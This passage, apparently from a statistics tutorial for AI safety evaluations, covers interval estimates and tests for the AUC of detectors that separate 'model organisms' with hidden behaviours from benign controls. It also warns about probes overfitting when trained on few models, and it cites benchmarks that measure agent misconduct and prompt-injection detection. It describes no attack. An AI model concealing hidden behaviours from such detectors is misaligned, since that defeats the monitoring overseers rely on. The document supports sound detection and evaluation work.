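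Drawing more resamples does not help, because it only reduces the random error that comes from not listing every possible resample. Ignoring the order of the draws, each group of six scores has 462 distinct resamples, so the two groups together have 462², or 213,444. The team could list them all, and every one would have an AUC of 1.

Zero-width intervals appear in AI safety papers. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a misalignment rate of 0.0%, with a bootstrap 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.0, after resampling 40 scenarios. This is a rate, not an AUC, but the cause is the same. If 5% of all such scenarios provoked misconduct, a sample of 40 would still contain none 13% of the time. The paper attributes some other models' wide intervals to the modest number of scenarios, but the zero-width interval comes from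 the same 40. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of prompt injection (hidden instructions in a model's input), gives bootstrap intervals for its other metrics but not for AUC, because they are unreliable when the AUC is near 1. It reports the variation across random seeds instead.

### The variance formulas

Formulas that skip the resampling fail in the same way. With *m* organisms, *n* controls and an estimated AUC of $A$, the variance that Hanley and McNeil used is

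$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}=\frac{A(1-A)+(m-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{mn}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen organisms both outscore a randomly chosen control, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one organism outscores two controls. In the example every organism outscores every control, so $A$, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are all 1 and each term in the numerator is zero. Hanley and McNeil also gave a shortcut that calculates both probabilities from the AUC alone, with $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, and these also equal 1 when $A$ is 1.

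The most common alternative, published by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson in 1988, uses the same placements as Obuchowski's method for clustered data but treats every case as independent. With perfect separation, all twelve placements are 1. They do not vary, so the estimated variance of the AUC is zero. Bamber's older formula, which corrects for small-sample bias, also gives exactly zero.

Cleves (2002), in *Comparative assessment of three common algorithms for estimating the variance*, compared these three formulas on simulated data. With continuous scores and more than about 30 cases per group, the formulas gave similar results, close to the true standard error. In smaller groups, all three tended to underestimate it, and more so as the groups' scores moved further apart. The smallest groups Cleves simulated had ten cases each, which is more than the team has.

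A common fix is to calculate the interval on the log-odds (logit) scale, which has no upper limit, and convert it back. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* gives an example with an AUC of 0.9, ten active compounds and many inactive ones. The standard error is 0.065, so an interval of two standard errors either side runs from 0.77 to 1.03, which goes above the maximum AUC of 1. On the logit scale, the estimate is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and the standard error is 0.065/(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.72. Taking two standard errors either side and converting back gives an interval from 0.68 to 0.97.

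For an AUC of 1, the logit is ln(1/0), which is infinite, and its standard error is 0/0. The interval does not exist.

Medical statisticians still have good reasons to recommend the logit interval. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, simulated studies with 20 cases, 20 controls and a true AUC of about 0.9. The logit interval's coverage was close to 95%, compared with 89% for the untransformed interval that SAS software uses. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) also found coverage close to 95% for logit intervals with DeLong's variance, with as few as 63 subjects in total. But the logit interval was impossible to calculate in only 14 of the 10,000 studies that Kottas and colleagues simulated. With six models in each group and the same true AUC, it would be impossible to calculate in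 more than a fifth of studies, so these recommendations don't apply to a sample of twelve models.

### One misordered pair

The problem with standard error bars begins before the AUC reaches 1. Suppose organism 6 had averaged 0.53 instead of 0.61, just below control 1's 0.54. One of the 36 pairs would then be in the wrong order, and the AUC would be 35/36, or 0.972.

A resample contains the misordered pair only if it includes both organism 6 and control 1. The chance that six draws all miss organism 6 is (5/6)⁶, or 33.5%, and the chance is the same for control 1. Both are present in 0.665², or 44%, of resamples. The other 56% have an AUC of exactly 1, even though the original sample's AUC is below 1.

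If a resample contains organism 6 *a* times and control 1 *b* times, its AUC is 1 − *ab*/36. Five values (1, 0.972, 0.944, 0.917 and 0.889) account for 97% of resamples. The 2.5th percentile, which is the interval's lower limit, is 0.833, because 2.9% of resamples have an AUC of 0.833 or less and only 0.7% have an AUC below 0.833. With only 1,000 resamples, about one run in five would give a lower limit of 0.889, the next common value.

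| Method | 95% interval, no misordered pairs | 95% interval, one misordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 1 to 1 | 0.83 to 1 |
| Basic bootstrap | 1 to 1 | 0.94 to 1.11 |
| DeLong | 1 to 1 | 0.90 to 1.05 |
| Hanley and McNeil | 1 to 1 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Logit with DeLong's variance | None | 0.67 to 0.998 |

Four methods agree exactly in the middle column, but their agreement does not show that the result is robust. If one organism's mean moves by 0.08, their lower limits range from 0.83 to 0.94, and the logit method's lower limit is 0.67. Three of the intervals also extend past 1.

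Hanley and McNeil warned against symmetric intervals close to 1. They translated a standard error into the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision, and advised an exact, asymmetric interval when fewer than about five of those pairs would be expected to be wrongly ranked. Their CT study was equivalent to 100 independent pairs with about ten wrongly ranked, so a symmetric interval was acceptable. By the same calculation, the team's study with one wrongly ranked pair is equivalent to ten independent pairs with 0.28 expected to be wrongly ranked, which is well below five. With perfect separation, the calculation becomes 0/0, so the number of equivalent pairs is undefined.

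Having few positive cases can make error bars unreliable even when the AUC is well below 1. In *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), Tasche studied this problem for banks, which may have only a few defaults on which to test a credit score. He warned that bootstrap intervals become less reliable with six or fewer defaulters because there are so few distinct resamples. He then simulated samples with 250 borrowers who did not default and a true AUC of 0.716. With five defaulters, basic bootstrap intervals covered the true value in 82 of 100 trials, and intervals from a variance formula covered it in 88. With 20 defaulters, both methods covered it in 95. The 82% figure has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap between 82% and 95%.

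One of Tasche's samples, from a version with 17 rating grades, shows how this happens. All five defaulters happened to have poor ratings, so the AUC was 0.952 and the bootstrap interval ran from 0.914 to 1. The true AUC was 0.714. The interval was narrow because the five defaulters resembled one another.

### Bias-corrected and smoothed bootstraps

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts which percentiles form the ends of the interval. The bias correction depends on how many resamples fall below the original estimate, and the acceleration depends on how leaving out each case in turn changes the estimate. Leaving out any one of the twelve models still gives an AUC of 1, so the acceleration formula divides zero by zero. The manual for *bootstrap*, a function in the Python library SciPy that uses BCa by default, warns that BCa limits may be "not a number" if all the resamples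 give the same result, and suggests trying another method. A user who switches to the percentile method gets an interval from 1 to 1, and the manual lists no warning for that case.

With one misordered pair, the BCa interval can be computed. If the bias correction counts ties as half, the lower limit is at about the 0.06th percentile, or the sixth-lowest of 10,000 resamples, where the AUC is 0.67. If ties count as zero, the limit falls to 0.56. The limit is not much use when it depends this much on a programming convention, though it is more cautious than most of those in the table.

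Smoothing replaces each score with a small bell curve centred on it, so that organisms and controls can overlap even if the observed scores do not. Tasche applied this to the AUC itself. A pair with organism score *x* and control score *y* no longer earns 1 or 0 but

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-y}{\sqrt{h_{\text{org}}^2+h_{\text{con}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the two values of $h$ set the widths of the bell curves. A standard rule of thumb gives widths of 0.054 for the original six organisms and 0.049 for the controls. The closest pair, 0.61 against 0.54, then earns 0.83 of a point, and the AUC becomes 0.989. Resampling the models with these widths held fixed gives a standard error of about 0.01, so the lower limit is roughly 0.97.

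Smoothing gives the interval some width, but that width comes mostly from the choice of $h$. Smoothing also spreads out the scores, so Tasche recommends rescaling them. After rescaling, the AUC in the example is 0.999 and the interval's width shrinks almost to zero again. Smoothing did not improve coverage in his simulations either. With five defaulters, the smoothed intervals covered the true AUC in 81 of 100 trials, compared with 82 for the ordinary bootstrap.

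### From accuracy to the AUC

The largest set of simulations on small AI evaluations concerns accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. For each value, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then calculated several kinds of interval for all 80,000 tests and counted how often each kind contained the true accuracy.

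Intervals based on the central limit theorem (the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error) had too little coverage, and so did bootstrap intervals. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was about right at every sample size for the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions, and for a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson interval was reliable but wider than necessary.

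Zero-width intervals explain much of this shortfall in coverage. Bowyer and colleagues say these intervals may be rare in practice, but they are common in small simulated tests. When true accuracy is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, every number of correct answers from 0 to *N* is equally likely, so 2/(*N* + 1) of tests have all answers right or all wrong, and therefore a zero-width interval. That is 50% of tests with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. Coverage with 3 questions therefore can't exceed 50%, and with 100 questions the zero-width intervals account for most of the 2.5-point shortfall. In real data from a 20-question tool-use benchmark, some standard intervals also had zero width, and others extended beyond 0 or 1.

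The same failure at the boundary affects the AUC, and a bootstrap does not fix it there either. The remedies do not apply directly to the AUC, because they need a count of independent successes and failures, such as correct and incorrect answers to 20 questions. The 36 pairs behind an AUC of 36/36 are not independent, because they are all formed from the same twelve models.

*What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show* (Kolev, Naskinova and colleagues, 2026) describes a blood test for sepsis that ranked all 28 patients above all 25 healthy volunteers, so DeLong's variance was zero and the bootstrap was useless. Applying Wilson's formula to the 28 × 25 = 700 pairs would have given an interval from 0.995 to 1. Kolev and colleagues rejected it because the pairs came from only 53 people. They instead reported a one-sided lower bound of 0.887, using a method that counts each person at most once.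 Wilson's formula gives 0.90 to 1 for the team's 36 pairs, an interval that looks reasonable but is just as invalid.

Bowyer and colleagues did not test the AUC. The most similar metric they tested was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of positive cases that set one off. Bootstrap intervals for the F1 score, which is not a simple average, also had too little coverage, while Bayesian intervals did well. But the F1 score depends only on the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives, and a Bayesian model of those counts is easy to write down. The AUC depends on the ranking of all the detector's scores, so a Bayesian interval for it needs further assumptions about how those scores are distributed.

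The remedies do apply if the team fixes an operating threshold before the test. If it had chosen 0.58, for example, the detector would have flagged all six organisms, and Wilson's formula would give a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1 for the true positive rate. The Bayesian interval would be 0.59 to 0.996. Both intervals assume that the six training runs are independent. They don't describe the AUC, which needs methods for comparing two small groups.

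## Intervals and tests that work with few models

Some methods can handle a perfect score because they do not estimate a variance from the sample. Instead, the team takes each possible true value and calculates how often a detector that good would produce a result at least as extreme as the observed one. It rules out every value for which this would happen less than 5% of the time. The smallest remaining value is the lower confidence bound.

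### The detection rate at a threshold

The calculation is simplest for a detection rate. Take again the threshold of 0.58, fixed before the test, at which the detector flags all six organisms. If the true detection rate is *p*, the detector flags six independent organisms with probability $p^6$. Setting $p^6=0.05$ gives

$$p=0.05^{1/6}=0.607.$$

Catching all six organisms is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, because a detector with that rate would still catch all six in about one study out of twenty.

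This is the one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, so its lower limit is $0.025^{1/6}$, or 54%. The one-sided bound suits a team that only wants to claim a minimum rate, provided it chose this version before seeing the result. By the same calculation, six controls without a false alarm are compatible with a false positive rate of up to 39% (one-sided) or 46% (two-sided).

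Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but this makes its intervals wide, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval. When the detector catches everything, Wilson's upper limit is 100%, so the interval can miss the true rate only if its lower limit is too high. The whole 5% error is therefore at the lower end, which is why Wilson's lower limit of 61% is almost the same as the one-sided exact bound.

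Doctors often use a shortcut called the rule of three. If none of *n* patients had a side effect, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*. The exact bound solves $(1-q)^n=0.05$, where *q* is the rate of side effects, or here of missed organisms. Taking logarithms gives $-n\ln(1-q)=3.0$, and the rule follows because $-\ln(1-q)$ is close to *q* when *q* is small. But *q* is not small when *n* is 6. If a detector misses none of six organisms, the rule gives a miss rate of up to 3/6, so a detection rate of at least 50%, while the exact lower bound is 61%. With three organisms, the rule gives a lower bound of zero, while the exact one is 37%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule only for samples above 30, where the difference is small. At *n* = 30, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% on the miss rate and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

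The rule is conservative, but there is little reason to use it when the exact formula can be computed on a pocket calculator. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* also favours a formula for zero events because it works at other confidence levels. For the six organisms, the exact bound is 68% at 90% confidence and 46% at 99%.

The team can choose the threshold after seeing the scores and still get the same bound, as long as the threshold falls in the gap between the two groups. Suppose it puts the threshold just below the lowest organism, at a score of 0.61. If fewer than 60.7% of all such organisms score above that point, then all six sampled organisms must have come from the top 60.7% of the population. The probability of that is $0.607^6$, or 5%, so the bound is unchanged. A lower threshold in the gap can only catch more organisms. *Distribution-free confidence bounds for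 ROC curves* (1991) uses guarantees of this kind to bound a whole ROC curve. The confidence levels for the two groups multiply, so the team can say with about 90% confidence (0.95²) that a threshold in the gap has both a detection rate of at least 61% and a false positive rate of at most 39%.

### How much a prior decides

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior, a probability distribution for the detection rate before the test. With a uniform prior (every rate equally likely), the probability density after six hits is proportional to $p^6$, which gives the earlier interval of 0.59 to 0.996. Bowyer and colleagues describe Clopper–Pearson as a Bayesian interval with the uniform prior removed. The lower limit is $0.025^{1/7}$ for the Bayesian interval and $0.025^{1/6}$ for Clopper–Pearson, so removing the prior changes only the exponent.

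A sceptic who has seen many detectors fail on new organisms might start with a prior proportional to $(1-p)^2$, which has a mean of 25%. Someone with a uniform prior would hold the same belief after seeing the detector miss two organisms. After six hits, the sceptic's density is proportional to $p^6(1-p)^2$.

| | Uniform prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Mean detection rate after 6 of 6 | 88% | 70% |
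| 95% interval after 6 of 6 | 59% to 99.6% | 40% to 93% |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 90%, after 6 of 6 | 52% | 5% |
| Probability that the rate exceeds 90%, after 60 of 60 | 99.8% | 96% |

With six organisms, two analysts who have the same data but whose priors differ by two imaginary misses will get tenfold different probabilities that the detector meets a 90% standard. With sixty organisms, their probabilities are nearly the same. Neither prior is unreasonable, so a Bayesian interval from six organisms needs to be reported with its prior, and preferably with the interval from a second prior for comparison.

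Bowyer and colleagues found good coverage with a uniform prior, but their main simulation drew the true accuracies from that same uniform distribution, so the result is weaker support for the prior than it looks. If most detectors in a field work badly on new organisms, a perfect score comes from a mediocre detector more often than a uniform prior implies.

### A bound for the AUC from disjoint pairs

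To get a similar bound for the AUC, the team needs independent comparisons. Many of the 36 pairs share a model, but the team can match each organism with a different control to get six pairs that don't. If the twelve training runs are independent, these six pairs are too. Ignoring ties for now, the probability that the organism scores higher than the control in each pair is the AUC.

There are 720 ways to form six such pairs. With perfect separation the choice makes no difference, because the organism scores higher in every possible pair. If the true AUC is *A*, the probability that the organism scores higher in all six pairs is $A^6$, so the one-sided 95% lower bound is again $0.05^{1/6}$, or 0.61. The lower limit of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.54. If ties are possible, the probability that the organism scores higher in a pair is at most the AUC, so both limits still hold. Neither requires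 an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

Kolev and colleagues calculated their bound of 0.887 for the sepsis test this way, using 25 pairs. They attributed it to the rule of three, but 0.887 is the exact value, and the rule gives 0.88.

The smaller group limits the number of disjoint pairs. If the team trained 54 more controls and the detector still separated the groups perfectly, the six organisms and 60 controls would give 360 comparisons but still only six disjoint pairs, and the bound would stay at 0.61. Training six more organisms and six more controls instead would raise the bound to 0.78.

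When a detector separates all six organisms from the controls, no method can use extra controls to rule out an AUC of 0.61 without assuming something about the scores. Suppose a detector works on 61% of organisms and gets the rest backwards. All the controls score close to 0.5, the 61% score far above them, and the others score far below, so its AUC is 0.61. It separates six organisms from the controls whenever all six come from the group it works on, which happens 5% of the time whether there are six controls, 60 or 6,000. Extra controls do tighten the bound on the false positive rate. If there are no false alarms, the upper bound is 39% with six controls and 5% with 60.

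The pairs have to be independent at the level to which the claim generalises. If the six organisms came from three families, and the team wanted to generalise to new families, it could use only one organism from each. Three disjoint pairs give a bound of 0.37, which does not rule out guessing.

Applying Wilson's formula to all 36 pairs gives a lower limit of 0.90, which is too high because the pairs are not independent. If they were, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 would rank all 36 correctly with probability $0.9^{36}$, or 2%. For normal scores with equal spread, the actual probability is 22%.

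Disjoint pairs work less well once the AUC is below 1. If organism 6 had averaged 0.53, just below control 1, the one-sided bound would be 0.42 for a pairing that put these two models together and 0.61 for any other. The team would have to choose the pairing before seeing the scores, and the bound would still depend on whether these two models happened to be paired.

### The shape of the ROC curve

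The bound of 0.61 holds even for the least favourable distribution of scores, which may be far from the real one. In *Confidence bounds when the estimated ROC area is 1.0* (2002), a paper for radiologists, Nancy Obuchowski and Michael Lieber simulated lower bounds for studies with an estimated AUC of 1 and found that the bounds depend strongly on the shape of the underlying ROC curve.

Two curves can have the same area under them but very different shapes. When organism and control scores have the same spread, the curve is symmetric. When organism scores are much more spread out, the curve rises steeply at first, because some organisms score above nearly every control, and then flattens, because others score below most of them. The extreme case is the detector that gets 39% of organisms backwards, whose curve goes straight up to 0.61 and stays there until the far right.

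For six organisms and six controls, the probability of perfect separation at each true AUC is as follows.

| True AUC | Normal scores with equal spread | Highest possible for any scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.60 | 0.5% | 4.7% |
| 0.70 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 0.80 | 6.3% | 26% |
| 0.90 | 22% | 53% |
| 0.95 | 42% | 74% |

The lower bound is the AUC at which a column reaches 5%. It is 0.78 if the scores are normal with equal spread in both groups, and 0.61 with no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If the scores are normal but one group's spread is three times the other's, the bound is 0.73, and at ten times it is 0.65.

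The observed standard deviations in the example, 0.073 for the organisms and 0.066 for the controls, make equal spread plausible, but six models in each group are too few to establish it. Even if the scores are normal, a 95% interval for the ratio of the true standard deviations runs from 0.4 to 2.9. The uneven results of Hollinsworth and colleagues also give reason to expect unequal spread when organisms have different hidden behaviours. A detector that works on 52% of organisms and cannot tell the rest from controls has an AUC of 0.76, and it too would achieve perfect separation in 5% of studies.

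The assumption about the shape of the score distribution matters even more with more controls. For six organisms and 60 controls, assuming normal scores with equal spread would give a bound of 0.95, compared with 0.61 if the scores can have any shape. Almost all of that difference comes from an assumption about how low an unusual organism can score, and six organisms are too few to test that assumption well.

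A team that assumes normality can use the size of the gap between the groups as well as the order of the scores. The group means in the example are 0.26 apart, or 3.7 standard deviations. If the groups also have equal spread, the exact calculation based on the noncentral *t* distribution gives a one-sided bound of 0.92. This bound is valid if the assumptions hold, but a seventh organism that averages 0.50 would undermine it more than the other results.

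Proportional odds is a somewhat weaker assumption that falls in between. Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, derived intervals for the AUC that exclude 0.5 when the standard rank test is significant. The test needs no assumption about shape, but the interval assumes proportional odds, according to R Documentation's *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test with Confidence Interval on Mann-Whitney Parameter*, which describes their software. The assumption is that some rescaling of the scores would turn both groups into logistic curves of equal width, one shifted relative to the other. The scores themselves can have any distribution, but one group can't be much more spread out than the other after the rescaling. Under this assumption, perfect separation of six from six has a probability of 5% at an AUC of 0.77, close to the figure for normal scores.

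### Interval formulas at an AUC of 1

Several published formulas for the AUC also return an answer at perfect separation, but the answers differ widely.

Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, treat complete separation as a special case. They normally use the variance estimate from *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (2024), which is zero at perfect separation like the others. In that case, they replace it with the largest variance that any distributions could produce. Birnbaum and Klose proved in 1957 that this is $A(1-A)/m$, where *m* is the size of the smaller group. The lower limit of the 95% interval is then

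$$\frac{m}{m+3.84},$$

or 0.61 for *m* = 6. This is Wilson's formula applied to six trials, and it again shows that only the smaller group counts.

Because of the special case, one mistake by the detector can raise the lower limit from 0.61 to 0.86. If organism 6 falls just below control 1, the AUC is 0.972 and the estimated variance is no longer zero, so the ordinary formula applies and gives an interval from 0.86 to 0.995. The limit of 0.61 is the trustworthy one. Schüürhuis and colleagues did not simulate groups smaller than 15, and they advise caution with small samples and large effects. For smaller groups, they recommend a permutation method, but this also divides by an estimated variance, which is zero at perfect separation.

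Newcombe (2005), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann–Whitney statistic*, compared several approximate methods and recommended his fifth, a modification of Hanley and McNeil's. For groups of equal size, it uses the same standard error formula as theirs with the shortcut for $Q_1$ and $Q_2$. Hanley and McNeil insert the observed AUC into the formula, which gives a standard error of zero when that AUC is 1. Newcombe instead tries each candidate for the true AUC and keeps those within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the observed value. At a candidate of 0.69, the standard error is 0.158, and 1.96 times that is the distance to 1, so the interval runs from 0.69 to 1. With one misordered pair, the lower limit falls to 0.65, as it should.

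Newcombe's formula relies on an assumption about the distribution of the scores, because it uses a shortcut that is exact for exponentially distributed scores. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models* overstates its generality by describing it as free of such assumptions. At an AUC of 0.69, the least favourable distribution would produce perfect separation 11% of the time.

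Kottas and colleagues wanted an interval that readers could calculate from a published AUC and the total sample size *n*. For studies with about 50 subjects and groups of similar size, they recommend

$$\hat A\pm\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat A(1-\hat A)}{0.75n-1}}+\frac{1}{2n}\right).$$

In their simulations with 40 subjects, this formula's coverage was close to 95%, about the same as the logit interval's, and it rose to as much as 98% with larger samples. With 40 subjects and a true AUC of 0.9, Bamber's interval had only 88% coverage, and an interval that assumes normally distributed scores had 90%. The recommended formula's median coverage was only 78% when one group was nine times as large as the other, and it also did badly when positive cases had a larger spread than negative ones.

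For the twelve models, the interval has a lower limit of 0.958. The square root is zero, so the interval's whole width comes from the last term, a continuity correction of 1/24. This correction compensates for using a smooth curve to approximate a statistic that moves in steps, and is not meant to measure uncertainty about new models.

The simulations do not show that the limit is reliable with so few models, because they covered 40 to 200 subjects and true AUCs up to about 0.9, where perfect separation almost never occurs. With six models in each group, perfect separation is common, and the formula then always gives an interval of 0.958 to 1. Even for normal scores with equal spread, its coverage is therefore at most 78% at a true AUC of 0.9 and at most 58% at 0.95. The limit also drops from 0.958 to 0.82 if a single pair is in the wrong order. For these reasons, a team should not report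 it.

Some software counts every subject as a trial. Stata (2009), the maker of a statistics package, corrected a bug that had given a user an interval of 0.0002 to 0.05 for an AUC of 1. In the meantime, it told him to calculate the exact interval for 109 successes in 109 patients, which has a lower limit of 0.967. But 109 patients form at most 54 disjoint pairs, which give a lower limit of 0.934. Kottas and colleagues also point out that the Clopper–Pearson guarantee does not hold when the AUC is treated as a simple proportion. For the team, twelve successes out of twelve give a one-sided lower bound of 0.78. This happens to match the bound for normal scores with equal spread, but it is not guaranteed for other distributions.

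For the example with six organisms, six controls and perfect separation, the methods give these lower limits:

| Method | Quantity | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% bound | What the limit relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson, 6 of 6 | Detection rate | 0.54 | 0.61 | Independent organisms |
| Wilson, 6 of 6 | Detection rate | 0.61 | 0.69 | An approximation |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | Detection rate | 0.59 | 0.65 | The prior |
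| Bayesian, sceptical prior | Detection rate | 0.40 | 0.45 | The prior |
| Disjoint pairs | AUC | 0.54 | 0.61 | Independent models |
| Schüürhuis and colleagues | AUC | 0.61 | – | Largest possible variance, normal approximation |
| Newcombe, method 5 | AUC | 0.69 | 0.76 | Variance formula for exponential scores |
| Proportional odds | AUC | 0.72 | 0.77 | Similar spread after rescaling |
| Normal scores, order only | AUC | 0.73 | 0.78 | Normal scores with equal spread |
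| Normal scores, with size of gap | AUC | 0.89 | 0.92 | Normal scores with equal spread |
| Twelve models as trials | AUC | 0.74 | 0.78 | No general justification |
| Wilson on 36 pairs | AUC | 0.90 | 0.93 | Invalid: the pairs overlap |
| Kottas and colleagues | AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | Invalid here: only the continuity correction is left |

Disjoint pairs give the safest bound for the AUC, which is the one to use if the organisms differ in kind. If all six come from one recipe and differ only in random seed, it is more reasonable to assume similar spread, and a bound between 0.7 and 0.8 is defensible if the team states that assumption.

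### The exact permutation test

A different question is whether the detector works at all. Suppose its scores have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour, so that organism scores and control scores come from the same distribution. The six "organism" labels are then equally likely to fall on any six of the twelve scores. There are

$$\binom{12}{6}=924$$

ways to choose six scores out of twelve, and only one of them puts all the organisms at the top. The *p*-value is therefore 1/924, or 0.001. A two-sided test also counts the arrangement with all the organisms at the bottom, which doubles it. This is the exact form of the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test. It needs no large-sample approximation, and a computer can list every arrangement when the groups are this small.

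With three organisms and three controls, there are only 20 arrangements, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05, for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that the test always gives a *p*-value above 0.05 with seven or fewer observations in total, but this is true only of the two-sided test. A one-sided test on three organisms and four controls can reach 1/35, or 0.03.

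The permutations have to match the design. Suppose the team trained a benign twin for each organism, using the same base model, random seed and amount of data. The test should then swap labels only within pairs, because if the detector does not work, either model in a pair is equally likely to score higher. Six pairs have 2⁶ = 64 arrangements, so if every organism scores above its twin, the *p*-value is 1/64, or 0.016. With four pairs, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/16, which is above 0.05.

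Pairing can still be a good design despite its larger minimum *p*-value. Each organism is compared only with its own twin, so the effects of anything the twins share, such as an unusual random seed, cancel. The test can therefore reach *p* = 1/64 even if some organisms score below other organisms' twins. The corresponding bound of 0.61 applies to the probability that an organism outscores its own twin, not to the AUC.

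The rank test also uses more information than a test based on a threshold. Tasche's *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* found it clearly more powerful than Fisher's exact test for small numbers of loan defaults. In the example with perfect separation, both tests give 1/924. If organism 6 had averaged 0.53, the rank test would give 2/924, or 0.002, because only one other arrangement separates the groups at least as well. Fisher's test would give 6/792, or 0.008, because it uses only the fact that five organisms and no controls exceeded 0.58.

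The *p*-value of 1/924 applies to the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, which is narrower than the hypothesis that the AUC is 0.5. For example, a detector that scores half of all organisms above every control and half below has an AUC of 0.5, even though it responds to the hidden behaviour. It would score all six tested organisms above every control with probability $0.5^6$, or 1/64. A team that wants to rule out an AUC of 0.5 whatever the distributions therefore has a *p*-value of 0.016 rather than 0.001.

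*Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) tests directly whether the AUC is 0.5 and uses the test to derive an interval for the typical difference between the groups, but the interval's coverage is guaranteed only as the samples become large. The test by Schüürhuis and colleagues also checks whether the AUC is 0.5, and when the groups are completely separated, it is significant at the 5% level with as few as four models in each. That is too lenient for the least favourable distribution of scores, under which a detector with an AUC of 0.5 could completely separate four organisms from four controls, in one direction or the other, in 12.5% of studies.

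A *p*-value of 0.001 is compatible with a lower bound of 0.61 on the AUC. The *p*-value is the probability that a worthless detector would perfectly separate the six organisms from the six controls. The bound is the lowest AUC at which perfect separation would not be surprising. It is low because even a mediocre detector occasionally separates the two groups perfectly, and how often depends on the shape of its ROC curve. The team can be confident that its detector responds to something that distinguishes the organisms from the controls, but not that the detector is good.

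The difference grows with the number of models. With ten organisms and ten controls, perfect separation has a *p*-value of 1/184,756, while the bound from disjoint pairs rises only to 0.74. Reporting the *p*-value alone would make a small study look much more conclusive about the detector's quality than it is. The *p*-value is also valid only if the team chose a single detector before the test, because testing many gives more chances for one to separate the groups by luck.

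## Training a detector on few models

The *p*-value of 1/924 and the bound of 0.61 assume that the team fixed its detector before it looked at the twelve models. But a probe needs training data, and the obvious source is the organisms and controls the team has just built. If the team trains and tests a probe on the same twelve models, the AUC will almost certainly be 1, whether or not the probe responds to the hidden behaviour. That result mostly reflects how many activation dimensions the probe can use, so the team needs to test the probe on new models to get evidence about the detector.

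### Twelve points in thousands of dimensions

Suppose the team averages each model's activations over its 200 transcripts, which gives one vector of, say, 5,000 numbers per model. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. Requiring every organism to score exactly 1 and every control exactly −1 gives twelve equations with 5,001 unknowns. These equations have a solution for any labelling, unless the twelve vectors satisfy an exact linear relationship. The team could therefore label the models at random and still find a probe that separates the two groups perfectly.

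Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens with fewer dimensions, a result that the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* present. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, with no exact relationships among them, the share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly is

$$\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{i},$$

which reaches 100% once *d* is at least *N* − 1. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry back to Steiner, who proved the cases of two and three dimensions in 1826. For twelve points the formula gives:

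| Dimensions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 50% | 89% | 99% | 100% |

Activation probes usually have far more than eleven dimensions. Even the 20 weight statistics that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated for each adapter would be enough to fit any labelling of 21 adapters, so their result depends on their test of the classifier on unseen adapters.

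The permutation test from the previous section leads to the same conclusion. A linear probe in 5,000 dimensions gets a training AUC of 1 under all 924 labellings, so the *p*-value is 1.

Training on individual transcripts does not help much. The 2,400 transcripts are still fewer than the 5,001 unknowns, so a probe could fit any labels. With far more transcripts, it could no longer fit an arbitrary label for each one, but it would still only have to recognise twelve models, because all the transcripts from a model share a label.

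Even simple probes can overfit when trained on few models. A difference-in-means probe's direction is the average activations of the organisms minus those of the controls. Each training model contributes to that direction, which raises its own score if it is an organism and lowers it if it is a control. If the activations were independent noise in 1,000 dimensions, the two groups' training scores would be about 17 standard deviations apart, but new organisms and controls would score the same on average. MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided this problem by finding their probe's direction without using the labels of the prompts they later tested.

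### Logistic regression on separated data

Most linear probes are logistic regressions, which convert the score into a probability π that a model is an organism:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_dx_d.$$

Training looks for the coefficients that make the observed labels most probable. With $y_i=1$ for organisms and 0 for controls, it maximises the log-likelihood

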